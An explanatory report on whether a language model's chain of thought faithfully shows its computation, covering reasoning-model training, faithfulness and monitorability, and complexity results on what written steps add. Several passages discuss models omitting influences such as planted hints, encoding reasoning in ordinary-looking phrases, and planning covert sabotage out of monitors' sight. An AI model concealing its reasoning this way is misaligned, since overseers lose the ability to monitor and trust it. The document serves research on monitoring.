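# Chain of thought as a scratch pad: what a model's written reasoning does and does not show about its computation

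## How a language model comes to write a chain of thought

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a language model writes before it gives its final answer. It may contain equations, false starts and a check of the result on a mathematics problem, or a plan and guesses about where a bug is on a programming task. Models do much better on many hard problems when they write a chain of thought first, and the leading commercial systems now do this routinely.

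A chain of thought may be closer to working notes than to an account of how the model reached its answer, though it reads like an account. The model may write these notes because its later computation uses them. An engineer tracing a mistake, or an investigator asking why an automated agent did something it should not have, needs to know how far to trust the text as an account. That depends on how models produce text and on what their developers train them to produce.

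### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software splits the input into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens, an operation called attention. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the input is "The capital of France is", it may assign nearly all of the probability to "Paris". One run through the layers is called a forward pass and produces one next token.

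Choosing the next token is a separate step, called sampling. The software can take the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random drawing, the same question may produce different reasoning if it is asked twice. The software then adds the chosen token to the input, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

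The loop treats reasoning and answer alike. The same layers produce both, one token at a time, and no separate component inspects the computation and writes up what it finds. Written tokens do have a special role, though. Through attention, a later pass can reuse activations from earlier positions, but only in layers above the one that produced them. In a conventional model, a result that emerges near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as a written token. (Some recent designs relax this. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported in autumn 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one before it writes a token, a technique known as recurrent depth.)

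A model can still perform more than one step of inference in a single pass, without writing any of them down. Suppose it is asked to name the mother of the singer of a certain song. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies which found that early layers can identify the intermediate person, here the singer, and that later layers can use this result to complete the answer.

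### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Researchers first had models write out their steps because a model that must answer in one forward pass has the same number of layers for a hard problem as for an easy one. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) kept the model's design but trained models to write intermediate results into a stretch of text that they called a scratchpad. In the training text for 29 + 57, 9 plus 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then 2 plus 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8, and the answer, 86, comes last. The carry is therefore already in the text when the model has to produce the tens digit.

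The team trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of up to ten. Models with a scratchpad learned to add once they were above a certain size, while models trained only on questions and answers failed even at a billion parameters, the largest size tested. On evaluating polynomials, a scratchpad raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%. With only 374 real programming tasks to learn from, however, a model that wrote out the effect of each line of code predicted 5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 10% for a model that predicted the output directly. The researchers needed more training data to get good results from the written steps.

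In that work, people had chosen the procedure, and the training text followed it line by line. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write out steps without training them to. They put a few worked examples, usually eight, into the prompt, and large models imitated the format on new questions. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The name "chain of thought" comes from this paper, and the researchers preferred it to "explanation" or "solution" partly because those usually follow an answer. When they had models give the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning.

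The worked examples turned out to be optional. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The procedure makes the loop described above easy to see. The researchers first had the model write its reasoning, then fed the question and the reasoning back in, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". The method brought no gain on commonsense questions, and accuracy on one test fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, although many of the model's chains of thought there were logically correct.

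Wei and colleagues also saw the text as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added in the same sentence that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question. Later writers have quoted the first half of that sentence more often than its qualification. The team examined 50 chains that had led one model to a correct answer, and found all but two of them logically and mathematically sound. This tested whether the written arguments were valid, and the researchers did not claim it showed whether the model's layers had used those arguments to reach the answers.

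Training began to replace prompting in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company used reinforcement learning, a method that lets a model try problems and strengthens whatever earned a reward, to improve how o1 used its chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. Models trained this way to write a long chain of thought before answering are now called reasoning models, and other developers soon built their own.

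### What the training rewards

OpenAI published few details of its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published many, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and its first model of this kind, R1-Zero, is about as pure a case as exists. For each question the training software sampled 16 complete outputs, each with reasoning followed by an answer. A simple program then gave points for a correct final answer, which it checked against a known solution or, for code, by running tests. It gave further points for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Each output's reward $r_i$ became a score relative to the rest of its group:

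$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 outputs are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0. The correct ones score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes outputs with positive scores more probable and outputs with negative scores less probable.

The score applies to the whole output, including the reasoning. A chain that wanders or contains an error gets full credit if the final answer is right, while a careful chain with a slip in the last line gets none. No term in the reward compares the text with the model's activations. DeepSeek's researchers left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model.

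The content of the text is still not arbitrary. The model reads its own tokens back, so a chain with correct intermediate results will often lead to a correct answer, and training will favour it for that reason. Training therefore selects for text that is useful to the model, which may or may not also describe its computation accurately.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. In one chain the model interrupted its solution with "Wait, wait" and wrote that this was an "aha moment" before starting the algebra again. We can infer from the reward only that outputs with such passages tended to score well enough for training to keep them, not that the passages record a sudden insight.

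Most products are not trained on the final answer alone. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for R1, its model for general use, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of examples written in a conversational style. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek also used models to grade responses to general requests. The helpfulness grader assessed only the text after the reasoning, to limit interference with the reasoning, but the safety grader assessed the whole response. Training therefore pushed R1's chain of thought to be readable and to look harmless. OpenAI took a different approach with o1, writing that it could not train user preferences or policy compliance into the chain of thought if it wanted to use that text for monitoring. Neither company described a reward for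 how accurately the chain of thought reports the model's computation.

### Raw text, summaries and later explanations

Text under a heading such as "reasoning" or "thinking" may not be the model's chain of thought, so a reader should check what it is before drawing conclusions from it.

The raw chain of thought consists of the tokens that the model wrote and then read back. Anyone can get it by downloading and running an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to handle the raw text from the company's open-weight models and notes that its hosted models do not offer it.

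Customers of the big hosted services usually see a summary of the model's reasoning or nothing. When OpenAI launched o1, it withheld the raw text and showed users a summary written by a model, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to keep the option of monitoring. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, the API still does not give access to the raw reasoning. It can return a concise or detailed summary, though JD42 reported in a thread on the company's forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, that the concise setting had stopped returning anything. Anthropic says that its Claude models also return a summary of their thinking, never the raw chain of thought, and many of them omit even the summary by default.

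An empty field therefore doesn't mean that the model wrote nothing. Both companies charge for the hidden reasoning, and OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response. That number, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, roughly indicates how much text a short summary replaces. The summary is also written by a model and may contain errors or omit factors that the raw text mentioned.

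An explanation that a user requests afterwards ("how did you get that?") cannot have helped to produce the answer. The model may not have its earlier reasoning to consult, either. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not carry reasoning from one turn to the next, and the instructions for gpt-oss tell developers to drop the old reasoning in the turn after a final answer. Without that reasoning, the model composes its explanation from the question and the answer, much as an outsider would. From GPT-5.6 on, OpenAI's default is to keep the earlier reasoning available where possible, so that the model can consult it.

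### Faithful, plausible, legible, monitorable

Arguments about chains of thought often go wrong because people use one word for several qualities. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the most important distinction, between faithful and plausible explanations. The paper predates chain-of-thought prompting and is about explanations of NLP systems in general. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that led to the model's output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

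Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that nobody can assess an explanation's faithfulness by reading it and judging how good it seems. Readers who need the explanation don't already know how the model works, so they have nothing to check it against and can judge only its plausibility. They added that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose, on a given kind of task or input.

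A chain of thought is *legible* if a reader can follow it. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, which made its chains of thought less legible. DeepSeek's language reward dealt with that problem but had no bearing on faithfulness.

A chain of thought is *monitorable* to the extent that an observer can use it to predict some stated property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a test. A text can be monitorable without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the input words that supposedly mattered most to its output. It highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them because they can tell when to distrust the output, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached it. Because the highlights reliably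 predict whether an answer is correct but nothing else, a claim that a chain of thought is monitorable has to name the property it predicts.

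## Reading the text as a report or as working notes

Most people take a chain of thought as a report of how the model reached its answer. On the working-notes reading, the model writes the text because its later computation uses it, much as someone doing long division writes down the remainders. Both readings can be right about the same passage, but not if the model uses something it did not write down or writes down something it does not use.

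Researchers often assume that a chain of thought is a report of the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods, the latest from June 2025. About 24% of the papers built a model or dataset around chains of thought and also claimed that these made it interpretable or transparent. Such claims were more common in some fields where mistakes can do serious harm, appearing in 17 of 27 papers on autonomous vehicles and 16 of 42 on medicine. These counts are rough, because GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own classification on only 83% of the papers they checked by hand.

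### Text that carries a computation without describing it

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues for the working-notes reading with a thought experiment. A person is in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, their memory resets to what it was when they entered. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word, and this repeats until the solution is on the board.

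Someone in this position would write down intermediate results to pick up after the next wipe. They might do several sums in their head and write only the last one. They might also use abbreviations or private symbols, because nobody else needs to understand the board. A visitor could easily misread it.

The person stands for the model, the words for tokens, and the ten seconds for the limited work that one forward pass can do. In symbols, let $S_0$ be the user's input, $M$ the procedure that runs the model and picks the next token, and $\oplus$ the operation of adding a token to the end:

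$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Levy and colleagues treat $M$ as a fixed function and count any random number used in sampling as part of the call. The sequence $S_k$ then determines what happens next. In computer science, a process's *state* is the information it needs in order to continue, whereas a log records what it has already done. Many different histories can lead to the same state, so the state alone may not show which one took place.

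Their worked example uses the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in many counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. One way to get the next number is to multiply the first number so far by the last, the second by the second-to-last, and so on, and then add up the products. With five numbers on the page, the sixth is

$$(1 \times 14) + (1 \times 5) + (2 \times 2) + (5 \times 1) + (14 \times 1) = 42$$

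A process that works this way needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to reach 42. But the list doesn't show the rule, or even that the process multiplies. Other rules produce the same list, including one that uses only the latest number and its place in the sequence. Its last step is 14 times 3. Nobody could tell the two processes apart by reading their notes, but an experimenter could by changing the 5 to a 6. The process that adds up products would then give 44, while the other would still give 42.

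Levy and colleagues add two variations. In one, the process computes two numbers at a time and writes down only the second, so the page shows 1, 5, 42. (The paper gives the intermediate values as 1, 2 and 5, apparently by mistake.) The process can continue from these notes, but they leave out half the results. In the other variation, the process adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. The page shows 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the process reports 42. These notes include every result, but a reader who takes the numbers at face value will misread them. Levy and colleagues argue that a model might likewise use a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something other than reconsidering.

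The examples show that language models could skip results or use codes, but not whether they do or how often. Levy and colleagues sometimes treat that question as settled and say without qualification that the tokens are not a faithful explanation. Elsewhere they say that the text is not *reliably* faithful, which fits the studies they cite much better.

Notes can also be good evidence without being an explanation. A reader who knows the Catalan numbers and sees 1, 1, 2, 6 can tell that the 6 is the first wrong result, even without knowing which rule produced it. An engineer tracing a mistake may need nothing more from the text.

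### What passes from one forward pass to the next

Levy and colleagues object to the word "scratchpad" because, they say, the tokens are the only thing that carries state between passes. People use scratch paper to supplement a memory that works without it, whereas the model, in their view, has only the tokens. Their claim seems to conflict with how attention works, since later passes can reuse earlier activations, including results that don't appear in the text. The software keeps some of the numbers from earlier positions in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

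Both statements are true, because the tokens determine the activations without displaying them. If someone deletes the cache, running the same model over the same tokens reproduces the same activations, so the cache adds no information. Similarly, the number 391 determines its prime factors, 17 and 23, but doesn't display them. A model can use a result it has already worked out, while a person with only the text would have to run the model again and then find out what the activations represent.

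The whiteboard analogy needs an addition to fit this. Suppose a sheet behind every word on the board records what the solver was thinking at that point. Only the solver can consult the sheets. If somebody burned them, the solver could reproduce them exactly by rereading the board from the beginning. So only the board has to survive, but a visitor who copied it would miss most of the work.

In the question about the singer's mother, for example, a later pass may use the singer's identity even though the name never appears in the text. A conventional model can leave a short inference like this one unwritten more easily than a long one, because it has to write a token to get a result from its top layers back to the bottom ones.

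The text on the screen is one more step removed. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, distinguishes the token history, which later passes use, from the readable characters that software produces from it. The model never reads those characters. More than one sequence of tokens can produce the same characters, so someone who copies a chain of thought and pastes it back in may not give the model exactly the same input. A researcher who edits a chain to see what happens needs to control for this difference, though it matters little to a casual reader.

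### Why the notes are often readable anyway

Someone has to design a process that adds 10 to every number. Language models, by contrast, learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which words carry their usual meanings. Levy and colleagues raise this point against their own view. They suggest that training on ordinary language may make a model more likely to reason in ways that match what the words mean. A private code would conflict with what the model learned, or would take extra computation to write and read.

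The model also processes its own notes with the same layers it uses for any other text. In the scratchpad addition from the previous section, the text records a carry of 1, and the next step adds 1 to the tens column. If the model uses the written 1 as a carry at that step, then the text accurately records what was computed. It doesn't show how the model added 9 and 7, but few readers need to know that.

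In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends treating a chain of thought less as a "purported narrative" of the model's reasoning and more as a tool, which can help with memory and planning on tasks that take many steps. Readers should then learn most from the text when the model needs the tool for the behaviour they care about. For example, planning covert sabotage seems complicated enough that a model would benefit from writing while it plans, but it has little reason to write anything to pick up an obvious cue.

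METR illustrates the difference with an invented case. A model is given a mathematics problem that it can't solve and the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its chain of thought, it writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, later adds 7, and answers 23. This account of where the numbers came from is false, but the text shows every step from the clue to the answer, and a reader could see that the model was not solving the original problem. METR calls such a text unfaithful in a strict sense and faithful in a relaxed one. The relaxed standard requires only that the text either contain every major step of the reasoning or acknowledge the clue.

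METR acknowledges a gap in this argument. A model that needs to write to work something out has to represent the work in the text somehow, but not necessarily in a way a person can understand. The need to write makes it likely that the information is there, and only the model's tendency to use ordinary language makes it likely that we can read it. But researchers have trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer correctly, so a model's answers don't always depend on its words having their usual meaning.

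Levy and colleagues also see a conflict between using the text as working notes and reading it as a report. The best notes for continuing a computation might be repetitive, out of order or hard for a person to understand, while a clear English account might leave out something the next pass needs. They leave open how severe the conflict is. There may be hardly any when the steps are ones a person would write down anyway, as in long addition.

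### How much a useful note explains

Barez and colleagues argue that even if a model uses its notes and we can read them, we may not have an explanation. They require three things of a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must be sound, meaning that they follow proper standards of reasoning. The steps must also be causally relevant. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, that step was not a reason for the answer. Finally, the text must be complete, disclosing everything relevant that caused the conclusion.

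Soundness is an odd requirement for faithfulness. A text that accurately recorded a model's bad reasoning would be faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's older definition, which requires only that an explanation represent the actual process, but Barez and colleagues would have to call it unfaithful. Someone investigating a failure wants such a text, so this report uses the older definition and treats the quality of the reasoning separately.

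The other two conditions differ because a written step can affect the answer even when the text leaves out something else that affected it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. It correctly works out that the third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter should be 30 cm. But the prompt also contains a false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm, and the model might copy that total without mentioning the hint. The written lengths may well have been part of the computation, but a reader would look for a mistake in the addition and miss the real cause.

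Barez and colleagues expect such omissions because a model does many things at once within a pass, while written text is sequential. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model might simultaneously recall the answer as a fact, recognise it from the multiplication table and compute it. A written solution that describes one of these routes leaves out the others. If the model can reach the answer without the route it described, removing that step may not change the answer.

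Parallel computation gives us good reason to think that a chain of thought omits things, but it doesn't show that the written steps are false or that the omissions matter for a particular question. Whether they matter depends on how much detail the reader needs. No useful explanation lists every parallel operation, and Barez and colleagues don't require a one-to-one match between text and computation. They also say that some of the evidence comes from small models and may not carry over perfectly to larger ones.

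Barez and colleagues also include the opposing view, held by some, that on hard problems a model needs its intermediate steps to reach the answer, so the text is a readable part of the computation and not a story about it. They treat this as a possibility with limited direct evidence, and note that it would mean judging faithfulness task by task. That is close to METR's position, although METR set out to defend the use of chains of thought, and Barez and colleagues to warn readers off them.

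Some readers don't need to know how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the justification against the patient's results and may rightly accept the diagnosis on that basis, because an argument can be good regardless of who wrote it or why. But the doctor can't use the justification to predict how the model will behave with the next patient, since that depends on the copying.

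Much of this disagreement persists because there is no accepted theory of how reasoning text produces an answer. Such a theory would have to specify which steps affect the answer, whether they do so through their meaning, and how to tell when the model had computed the answer before writing anything. If a model computes its answer in the forward pass that processes the question and then writes a chain of thought, that text did not cause the answer. If we accept only text that caused the answer, we should set this chain of thought aside, even if it happens to describe the computation correctly.

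A conventional model cannot do all of its thinking in writing, because every written token comes out of a forward pass that does unwritten work. Even when the text caused the answer, a reader who has only the text will miss part of the computation. Anyone who needs the whole computation has to study the model's internal activity as well as its text.

### How people explain their own choices

Psychologists have run into a similar problem with people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

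They also retell an experiment that Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them said the hint had helped, even under persistent questioning. One, a psychology professor, reported picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

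Nisbett and Wilson accept that the professor may have had this image and that it may have helped him, but they deny that it was the process by which he solved the problem. They argue that people often describe an intermediate result and feel that they have described how they got it. The image played roughly the same role in the professor's solution as 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 plays in reaching 42.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking up a record of their own thinking. If so, an outsider should do about as well, and one experiment tested this. People read a portfolio about a woman, judged her in several respects, and rated how much various facts had influenced each judgment. Outsiders who had not read the portfolio estimated the same influences from a brief description. For judgments of her intelligence, the readers'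 accounts correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For how much they liked her, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about the same. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate account shows no special insight unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess would be.

We can hold a chain of thought to the same standard. A text that contains what anyone would expect, given the question and the answer, may be correct, but it gives little evidence that the model worked that way.

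In other respects the comparison with the stocking buyers fails, mostly because of timing. They explained a choice they had already made, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer, and later passes take it as input. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, objected to treating everything people say about their own thinking alike. They argued that people give inaccurate accounts when an experimenter asks about something they never paid attention to, because they then have to infer an answer. People who think aloud while they work can simply say what is on their mind. The stocking buyers are more like a chatbot asked afterwards how it got its answer, particularly if it no longer has its earlier reasoning.

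A model's written reasoning is closer to working on paper than to thinking aloud. In the cases of thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon trust most, speech is a by-product that doesn't change the thinking, whereas a model's later computation can depend on what it wrote. Ericsson and Simon also cite earlier research in which people described things for their own future use. These descriptions were compact and full of private references, and people had to do extra work to make themselves understood by others. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't require a model to do that extra work, although the model starts out with habits learned from text that people wrote for each other.

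Ericsson and Simon also give a useful rule for weighing what people say. Someone who only agrees that they broke a problem into parts may be guessing. If they name specific parts, and these fit both the problem and other evidence of what they did, their account is hard to explain unless they remember doing it. Similarly, a specific intermediate value in a chain of thought that reappears in later steps is better evidence than a sentence such as "I considered this carefully".

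### What each reading predicts

Because both readings can fit the same fluent page of reasoning, researchers have to intervene, or look inside the model, to tell them apart.

| What the researcher does | If the text is a full and accurate report | If the text is working notes |
|---|---|---|
| Plants an influence that changes the answer | The text mentions the influence | The text may omit it, unless the model had to work on it in writing |
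| Changes an intermediate result in the text | No clear prediction, since a log can be accurate without affecting anything | The answer changes if later steps need that result |
| Moves from easy tasks to hard ones | The text is equally accurate on both | The answer depends more on the text, which also contains more of the work |
| Examines the model's internal activity | The activity matches the steps in the text, with no important steps missing | Some results that the model used never reached the text |

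These predictions are for pure cases. A real chain of thought may be accurate about the arithmetic but leave out why the model chose its approach. Some passages may be neither report nor notes. The model may write them because similar solutions in its training data contained them, and then not use them.

Boman proposes comparisons to help sort these cases, but reports no results. A researcher has a model answer directly, then again after each of four texts: its own chain of thought, a correct chain supplied by the researcher, a chain with one small error, and an irrelevant text of the same length. If the small error carries through to the answer, the model was using that step in something like its ordinary sense. If the irrelevant text helps as much as the model's own reasoning, the benefit comes from the extra tokens rather than their meaning, and reading them closely will reveal little.

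The hardest result to interpret is an answer that stays the same however the researcher edits the text. The model may have reached its answer early and then described accurately how it got there, or it may have written a plausible argument for a conclusion it reached another way. Editing the text cannot distinguish these cases, so the researcher has to either introduce an influence whose effect on the answer is known in advance or compare the text with the model's activations.

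## Why writing steps lets a model solve harder problems

The working-notes reading assumes that a model gains something by writing. What it gains is mainly room for more operations in a row. Because the number of layers is fixed and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, a model may run out of layers on a problem that needs many operations, each depending on the result of the one before. A longer input gives every layer more positions to work on at once, but it adds no layers. (Recurrent depth loosens this limit.)

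### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps them two at a time and then asks for the final order. Here are six swaps, with the full order written out after each one.

| Swap | Positions that change places | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
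| 5 | 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | E B D C A |

A model can write the right-hand column one letter at a time. For the second letter of the last row, it has to look up the sixth swap, find that position 2 changes places with position 4, and copy the fourth letter of the row above, which is B. Every other letter takes the same small amount of work, even in the six-thousandth row, so a fixed number of layers can be enough for a list of any length. Each finished letter goes back into the first layer as input, so the next step can use all the layers again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

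A model that has to answer immediately must do all the work in one pass through its layers. If it handled one swap per layer, it would fail on problems with more swaps than layers. It can handle more by working in parallel. The lower layers could merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, 3 and 4 into another, and 5 and 6 into a third, and higher layers could then merge the results. Each round of merging roughly halves the number of rearrangements left, so six swaps take three rounds and 1,000 swaps take ten.

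In principle, a single pass can therefore handle six swaps without much difficulty. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and the number of layers is fixed, so this method fails once the list is long enough.

### A shortcut that works for three cups

With three cups, there is a method that avoids the growth altogether. Number the positions 0, 1 and 2, and count as on a clock with three hours, so that 3 is the same as 0 and 4 is the same as 1. When positions $a$ and $b$ change places, a cup at position $x$ moves to

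$$x' = a + b - x$$

The formula sends a cup at $a$ to $b$, sends a cup at $b$ to $a$, and leaves the third cup where it is. Now write $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ for the sums $a + b$ of three successive swaps. Applying the formula three times puts the cup at

$$s_3 - s_2 + s_1 - x$$

The signs keep alternating in longer lists. To find the final position, a model needs only the total of the odd-numbered sums, the total of the even-numbered sums and the number of swaps. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, it can add up each group all at once, without working out the cup's intermediate positions.

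Mathematicians call a group of rearrangements *solvable* if it breaks down into pieces where the order in which you apply the rearrangements doesn't matter. The rearrangements of three or four objects are solvable, but those of five are not, which is why the example uses five cups.

Parity, the question of whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, is another task that looks sequential but need not be. A person would probably go through the list one item at a time, but a model whose numbers are precise enough to count can count the ones in a single step. Li and colleagues therefore class parity as easy to do in parallel, although Pan and colleagues give it as an example of a problem that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot solve.

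### What a single pass cannot do

The proofs in this area concern transformers, the standard design for language models, built from the attention layers described earlier. They compare a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn some zeros and ones into a single zero or one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count. The *depth* of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it.

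TC0 is the class of problems that circuits made of these gates can solve if the depth stays the same however long the input gets and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each gate may have any number of inputs. These circuits resemble a forward pass, which also has a fixed depth and can be very wide.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it has to answer at once. Their proof limits the precision of the numbers inside the model to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of bits. That is just enough to tell positions apart and add things up across them. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the choice of precision changes what a transformer can do.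 With unlimited precision, the model might do more. If the number of bits doesn't grow at all, a single pass can do less and cannot compute parity on long inputs.

The second half of the argument is a theorem that Barrington published in 1986. It concerns a list of rearrangements of five objects and asks whether together they put every object back where it started. Barrington showed that this question is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1. Circuits for NC1 use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as the number of rounds does when a model merges swaps in pairs. A TC0 circuit that could track five objects could therefore be used to solve every problem in NC1. (The theorem allows any rearrangement at each step. Restricting the steps to swaps doesn't make long lists easy, because four swaps are enough to produce any order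 of five cups.)

Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. So the result is conditional on TC0 and NC1 being different. If they are, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can track five cups through lists of every length in a single pass, however it is trained.

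That leaves open how often the model would fail, since a method that fails on even one list in a million doesn't solve the problem. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Ceiling of a Task*. They draw a random list from the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and ask for the combined result. They argue that once the list is long enough, a single pass does essentially no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. This claim must also assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, because proving it without that assumption would prove that they do.

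### How many written steps are enough

Writing steps can let a model solve harder problems, but how much it helps depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what different numbers of steps add. In the table, $n$ is the length of the input.

| Number of written steps | Scale for an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can do |
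|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic in $n$ | About 10 | Little or nothing more than without writing |
| Linear in $n$ | About 1,000 | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| Quadratic in $n$ | About 1,000,000 | Find out whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Any fixed power of 1,000 | Solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

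The five cups can stand in 120 different orders, so tracking them is a process with 120 states. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for such processes, the model writes the new state after each input item, much as the cup table gives the new order after each swap. Most of the technical work is in showing how attention can find the next input item at each step, however long the input is.

Merrill and Sabharwal did not find any concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. An argument from Li and colleagues makes this less surprising. If a model writes ten tokens, each either 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of thought. A wide but shallow circuit could try all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. With 1,000 tokens, there are far too many possibilities for this to work.

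Li and colleagues also proved the more general result that a transformer can imitate any circuit with $T$ gates by writing $T$ tokens, each giving the output of one gate. At every step, the transformer looks up the two values that feed into the next gate and computes that gate's output. The numbers inside the model need only a constant number of bits, although the list of numbers for each token has to grow slightly as the input gets longer. Their theorem allows different weights for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal require one model to handle all lengths.

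Both papers make simplifying assumptions about the model. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions, for instance, use an idealised form of attention that gives equal weight to each position it selects, and they modify a standard step that rescales the numbers between layers. Their results about what a transformer cannot do hold without these changes. They also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

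In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer of constant size can solve basic mathematical problems, including arithmetic, by writing out derivations in common mathematical notation. They proved the same for decision-making problems that people solve by dynamic programming, which builds up the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones. Readable steps can therefore be enough to solve these problems, although the proof does not show that a model has to use them.

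### What the proofs leave open

The results in the table show that some setting of the model's weights would work, but not that training will find it. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, training can't produce a model that solves a problem if no setting of the weights can solve it, but a problem that some setting can solve may still be impossible to learn in practice. Nye and colleagues encountered this difficulty with computer programs, where their models needed more training data before writing out the steps helped.

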